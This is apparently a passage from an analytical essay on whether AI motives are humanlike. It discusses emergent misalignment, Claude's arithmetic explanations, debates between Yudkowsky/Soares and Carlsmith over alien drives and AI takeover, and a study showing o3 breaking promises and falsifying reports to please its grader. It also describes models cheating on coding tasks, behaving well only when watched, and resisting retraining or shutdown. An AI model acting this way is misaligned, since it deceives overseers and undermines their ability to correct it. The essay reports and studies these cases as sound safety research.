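Some odd behaviour fits this account well. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would design an assistant to say this, but a human shopkeeper might. The characters a model plays need not be human. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude such a goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, including Yudkowsky's essay on the lever, so the network probably produced a goal that suited an AI character.

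Yudkowsky's 2008 warning applies differently to the Assistant character and the network. The warning requires a cause for any humanlike trait, and the character's human traits have a known one in the training text. The network is still a strange object that learned by a strange process. If the Assistant says it is frightened, a reader may reasonably expect it to keep behaving like a frightened character, but would need separate evidence to conclude that the network is afraid.

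### A model that learned to write insecure code

The most striking support for the idea of character selection comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The examples contained nothing about violence or power. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

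The insecure code alone might have caused this effect, so the team also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests. The user now asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. This model showed almost no misalignment on the same questions.

If training selects a character, it should matter whether the user asked for a flawed answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose the network initially gives a malicious Assistant a probability of 1 per cent and a decent one 99 per cent. A malicious programmer deliberately puts a flaw in half of its answers, and a decent one does so by accident in one answer out of a hundred. A single flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, from 1:99 to 50:99, which raises its probability to about 34 per cent. But when the user has asked for the flaw, a decent teacher's assistant would supply it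 as readily as a malicious one, so the odds stay at 1:99.

After thousands of such examples, the calculation would make malice nearly certain, but in practice Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only about one time in five. Other characters, such as a careless programmer, also fit the examples and could account for some of the difference. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat this kind of training as only an update on evidence.

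The result is good evidence that a person can predict how the Assistant will change by asking what sort of human would behave that way. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, found a pattern of activity in misaligned versions of GPT-4o that strengthened or weakened the bad behaviour when they turned it up or down. The same pattern was active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the network had apparently reused what it had learned about villains. Writing a crime novel requires the same knowledge, so having it does not make the network itself a villain.

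### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In a second experiment, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute whose components were easier to interpret, and identified which components contributed to the answer. They then suppressed or activated some of these components in the original model to check that the answer changed as expected.

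One group of components in the network roughly estimated the sum, while another worked out only the last digit, having in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school instead, writing that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

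People usually explain this kind of sum by saying they carried the 1, so the character's explanation was perfectly human, but it was wrong about the network. Pretraining taught the model to add and separately taught it what people write when they explain addition. Nothing required the two to match, so the mismatch doesn't imply that the model was lying. People misdescribe their own thinking too, and some check sums by estimating the size and looking at the last digit, so the network's method isn't wholly alien. The experiment covers one small model and a simple task, and the tracing captures only part of what the network does. Still, it is a clear case where "carries the 1" accurately describes the character but not the network.

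Language models also make mistakes that seem inhuman. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues don't think such errors refute their theory. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better, and a network may similarly fail to portray a knowledgeable assistant. This is a reasonable explanation for miscounted letters, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any inhuman behaviour can be explained as a bad portrayal of the character. The theory is better supported where it predicts something in advance, such as the effect of changing the user's request in the insecure-code experiment.

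### Does post-training make models less human?

The commenter's condition about pressure to function well among humans is a fair description of post-training. But Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-training made models less like humans on Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each entry is a written transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real English words and another for made-up ones.

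The models read the transcripts and assigned a probability to each response before seeing it. Binz and colleagues scored them by

NLL = −(1/N) Σ log P(the response the person gave)

where N is the number of responses and a lower score means a closer match to human behaviour. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to giving the actual response a probability of about 21 per cent on a typical trial. The team then compared base models, which have gone through pretraining only, with post-trained versions of the same models, in three families whose weights are public (Qwen, Llama and Olmo).

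The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, so these differences are very small, but they are consistent and have been growing. Among instruction-following Qwen models, the difference rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

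After post-training, the models' single best guess of what a person would choose was right less often. Greater confidence alone would not explain this, because it would stop the models from reproducing the randomness in human choices without making their best guess less accurate. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training, which rewards correct answers, overwrites what the base model had learned about human shortcuts and biases. Consistent with this, the gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks.

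The experiment measured how well models predict what thousands of different participants did, so it doesn't refute the persona selection model, though the paper's title could easily be read that way. In the main tests, the researchers left out the formatting that marks a conversation with the Assistant, and including it made the predictions worse. The scores therefore mainly show that the network has become slightly worse at simulating ordinary people. They provide little evidence about the Assistant, who could be a recognizably human character and still make fewer reasoning errors than most participants. They also don't measure motives, since a model could predict every human mistake without having any humanlike goals.

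Further training can also make a model behave more like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model trained on responses from an earlier version of the dataset. On experiments it had not trained on, it matched people better than before this training, with an effect of 0.28. Whether training does this depends on which behaviour it rewards, and developers of commercial assistants mostly reward correct and useful answers.

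### Is there anything behind the character?

If the Assistant's traits explained everything an AI did, people could safely reason about it much as they do about other people. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behavior those traits explain. At one extreme, some people picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. The monster has alien goals and could drop the mask. In the view at the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and it has no more goals of its own than the laws of physics do.

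There are some reasons to expect the character to explain much of a model's behavior. After pretraining, the network can already simulate people who pursue goals, and adapting this ability is probably easier than developing a new one, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Post-trained models also mostly behave like base models outside conversations. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversational formatting, it continued the request as though it were part of a computer file.

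In a coin-flip experiment, researchers wrote a message in the user's voice that assigned a harmless problem about dice if the coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, whereas its base model typically gave the two about equal chances across fifty versions of the test. The Assistant's preference had therefore affected text that the network was writing as the user. The experiment cannot show whether the network has acquired the preference itself or the Assistant's traits only carry over to other characters.

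Heavier post-training may also weaken the theory. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't based on human characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could.

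They also describe a way for an AI to deceive people without containing a monster or a dishonest character. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play an honest Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth, so studying the two characters would reveal no dishonesty, although the system as a whole would be hiding what it knows.

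## Does safety depend on AI having humanlike motives?

An AI's underlying motives may differ from those of the character it plays. How much this matters depends on how closely those motives must match human ones for the AI to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think the match would have to be extremely close, and that nobody knows how to achieve it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, disagrees. He summarizes the central argument of their 2025 book in four steps:

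1. Current methods produce AIs with "a complex tangle of strange alien drives" that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that humans would find worthless.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, the result will be catastrophic.

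The first premise allows for AIs that behave well today. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chatbot's friendliness as the point where many forces inside it currently balance. Very different sets of forces could produce the same friendliness now but balance at different points once the AI is much more capable.

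They support the second premise by extending what Yudkowsky said about humour in 2008. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue that human emotions are only one way of doing useful mental work. A person investigates a strange noise out of curiosity, but an AI could instead estimate the information's likely value and investigate whenever that justifies the effort. It could also do without boredom. They imagine a superintelligence that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then turns the remaining galaxies into the best kind and eats that forever. It knows that a human would find this dull, but it doesn't care. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that the future could go badly even if an AI had every human value except a liking for novelty.

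### Does training on human writing help?

Language models seem to have an advantage over the AIs Yudkowsky discussed in 2008, because they learn from human writing. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, part of the online resources for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but add that "this doesn't help much".

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a million monkeys at typewriters, who will not type the collected works of Shakespeare. If you ask only for the first act of *Hamlet*, and change every typing error to the nearest real word, the monkeys' chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. (Even "to be or not to be" has 18 letters and spaces, so a monkey hitting 27 keys at random would need about 27¹⁸ attempts, or 6 × 10²⁵.) Similarly, human text gives an AI concepts such as kindness, and some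 of its drives may become loosely connected to them, but they think the AI would still be very far from caring about kindness in the way people mean it.

The comparison shows that an enormous improvement may not be enough, but it doesn't show that this is true of AI. Monkeys type at random, whereas training corrects a network after each error, which is why a language model can recite long passages of *Hamlet*. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that developers have a text of *Hamlet* to train on but no equivalent text for an AI's motives. That difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on how training shapes motives, which the comparison with monkeys doesn't address.

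Carlsmith thinks human text helps more than they allow. Natural selection couldn't make early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. It instead produced substitute motives such as sexual desire, and contraception later let people satisfy that desire without having children. A language model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness before post-training begins, so post-training could make it care about them directly. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks it is more likely to care if it has the concept early.

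He uses "humanlike motive" to mean a motive built from human concepts, whether or not any human has it. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have a humanlike motive in this sense, so such a motive may be terrible.

Carlsmith also objects to how pessimists use evidence. If the unstable "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot was evidence that good behaviour is hard to train, he argues, the scarcity of later Sydneys should count as evidence against that. A reader replied under the essay that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic before Sydney, and that their theory leads them to expect weak AIs to behave well in many new situations. If the reader is right, their theory predicts good behaviour by weak AIs almost as strongly as Carlsmith's view does, so that behaviour is only slight evidence for his view.

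### How accurate do an AI's motives have to be?

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, so he asks whether catastrophe would follow. He agrees that if an AI ruled the universe and reshaped it to suit its values, small flaws in those values could make the result worthless. But he doesn't think developers should try to build such a ruler. Even an AI with perfect values would have reason to take control. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this requires less precision.

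He compares such an AI to an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Classifiers do not process images as people do. If someone adds barely visible noise to a photograph of a gorilla, the classifier may label it a school bus. Yet it can still reliably label ordinary photographs of cats, including many unlike those in its training. The way it processes images guarantees mistakes on some pictures, but not on the ones that people actually show it. An AI that follows instructions has a similar task, because it has to sort its possible actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. To show that alien motives would lead to catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the AI will sort wrongly in the situations it actually meets, and that its errors will include grabbing power.

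Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is harder to predict, but it may still refuse every lie that matters. People also have different ideas of what honesty means in unusual cases, and they still manage to trust each other.

This tolerance for error applies mainly to rules about actions. Recognizing a cat is easier than creating the most catlike picture possible, because a search for the extreme case is likely to find the flaws in one's concept of a cat. Carlsmith therefore wants an AI to treat honesty as a rule about what it does now, so that it refuses to lie even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI that aimed to minimize the total number of lies might find a drastic way to do it.

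Carlsmith also objects to the third premise. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more resources. Carlsmith replies that an AI with some interest in taking over might still decide not to try, because the attempt might fail or its other motives might weigh against it. This is a good reply for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with safety research. It is much weaker for a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways.

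An AI that powerful might also find a way around its own scruples. If it is pursuing a long-term goal and refuses to lie, it can look for a way to gain power without lying. Developers could make the rule against lying absolute, but then the AI might become useless, since almost anything it says has some small chance of counting as a lie. If the rule is weaker, the AI might break it when the stakes are high. Carlsmith regards these as some of the main difficulties with his approach. But they would arise even if the AI had thoroughly human scruples, so they are not reasons to fear alien motives in particular.

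### What happens when the AI becomes much more capable?

An image classifier is no smarter in use than it was in testing, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have options that no human or AI has had before, so for it "practically every choice becomes extreme" (*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*). They compare this to modern food, most of which would have been exotic to our ancestors. A taste for sweetness that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to ice cream. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they suggest that a smarter Claude might invent something that is to harmlessness what birth control is to reproduction.

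This is a better argument than the one from strangeness alone because it gives a reason to expect failure in the situations that matter. Carlsmith answers that developers may be able to keep the jump small. They could make an AI more capable while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work after release, so the AI could not tell which tasks they would check.

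The plan fails if the more capable AI has learned to behave well only when it thinks it might be in a test, and Carlsmith is very worried about that. A company racing its competitors also may not want to take the time to test thoroughly. He thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. He hopes earlier AIs will help researchers find an alternative before anyone has to.

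### Can anyone test the argument?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables instead of testable predictions. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and write that critics accuse it of work that will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about current training methods should make predictions about current AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, treat an AI's friendly behaviour as very weak evidence about its motives, because many different motives could produce it. Barnett and his co-authors reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

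But we trust the colleague because we know a lot about humans, and very few of them poison their coworkers. Yudkowsky warns that we lack this knowledge about AIs, so the example assumes that AIs are like humans, which is the point in dispute. The complaint about testability is fairer, because if friendliness is almost no evidence either way and misbehaviour confirms the theory, it is hard to see what current AIs could do to count against it.

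Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that AIs have alien drives that "only mostly coincide with helpfulness", and list cases where the two did not coincide. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person.

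Both descriptions are too easy to apply. People have already written nearly every kind of bad thing that a chatbot might write, so "human drives" fits almost any misbehaviour. "Alien drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness" fits almost any mixture of good and bad behaviour. An experiment can distinguish two motives only if it changes something that would matter to an AI with one motive but not to an AI with the other.

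Barnett and colleagues also doubt that AI capability will jump suddenly. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in a similar middle range, where developers can find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But developers can fix only the problems they notice, and an AI with the wrong motive may behave well while someone is checking.

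### "Illusions" and "marinade"

Some AIs write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can be very odd. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published transcripts in which versions of OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" in ways that made little sense. Carlsmith writes that the transcripts gave him a creepy impression of a "strange, alien mind", though he is unsure how to interpret them.

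Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who worked on the study, discussed these words in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Early in training, the model uses them about as often as they appear on ordinary web pages, and they become far more common as training continues. Schoen finds that they make sense about a third of the time. His best guess is that they are a kind of shorthand, like the notes people write to themselves on their phones, and that they drift because nothing in training keeps them close to standard English. They are also more frequent when the model answers hard science questions than in tests of whether it will misbehave, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were using them to hide bad intentions.

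So the transcripts are good evidence of strange writing but only weak evidence of strange goals. Schoen, who has read a great deal of this material, thinks researchers have, if anything, become too wary of anthropomorphism, and treats it as one reasonable tool among several.

### Whom does the model try to please?

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave just like one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two goals by giving models false beliefs about the grader.

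They used four versions of o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. For each test they made two copies of a version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI responded, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

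gap = R(grader wants the style, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model used the style. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. (For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, which makes a rise from 90 to 99 per cent count for more than one from 50 to 59.)

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training whether the grader was set against OpenAI's leadership, the users or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the researchers set those other parties against one another. The model had apparently become more responsive to the grader rather than to authority in general.

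In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
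|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents did not cause the lying. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader wanted it almost stopped the lying. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task that pressured the model to falsify reports.

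The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the trend was weak or uncertain on some of the coding tasks. It also doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, since the versions tested had no safety training. But it is the kind of evidence Barnett and colleagues asked for, because the gap could have stayed flat.

The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares on an important point, because training made the model care about something its developers had not intended and ordinary tests might never have revealed. It fits less well with their picture of a tangle of alien drives, since trying to please whoever is grading is a single, familiar human motive. That motive also doesn't require any ambition to control the future, although the experiment cannot establish whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Either way, the motive is dangerous,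 whether we call it human or alien, because it gives the model no reason to behave well once it believes that nobody is grading it.

### The dangers of humanlike motives

Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But people are fairly safe to live with partly because other people can stop them. A commenter on a repost of their essay pointed out that a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, since that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's and probably be selfish.

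Humanlike motives might also lead an AI to react to its situation as a person would. Developers copy an AI, test it with invented emergencies, alter its values and switch it off. A human in that position would probably see this as imprisonment, brainwashing and death, and would resist. Carlsmith writes that the restraints he wants to build into an AI's motives serve the same purpose as external chains and cages. He worries that advanced minds may strongly tend to want to go their own way.

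Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed the story of the resentful AI because nobody had explained how a machine would get the circuitry for revenge. The persona selection model suggests where at least the vengeful behaviour could come from. Human writing contains many servants and prisoners who rebel, and a network that can portray them might come to portray the Assistant as one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares would not find this account reassuring, since they argue in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that what matters is the machinery that determines which mask the AI wears.

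A kind character would not necessarily make an AI safe. Somebody who cares about other people may refuse to let anyone change that, and an AI with the same attitude could resist retraining for admirable reasons, even if its developers were trying to correct a mistake in its values. Developers want an advanced AI to accept correction and shutdown, but few people, real or fictional, would accept either. Because human writing offers so few examples of this trait, developers will probably have to train it deliberately.
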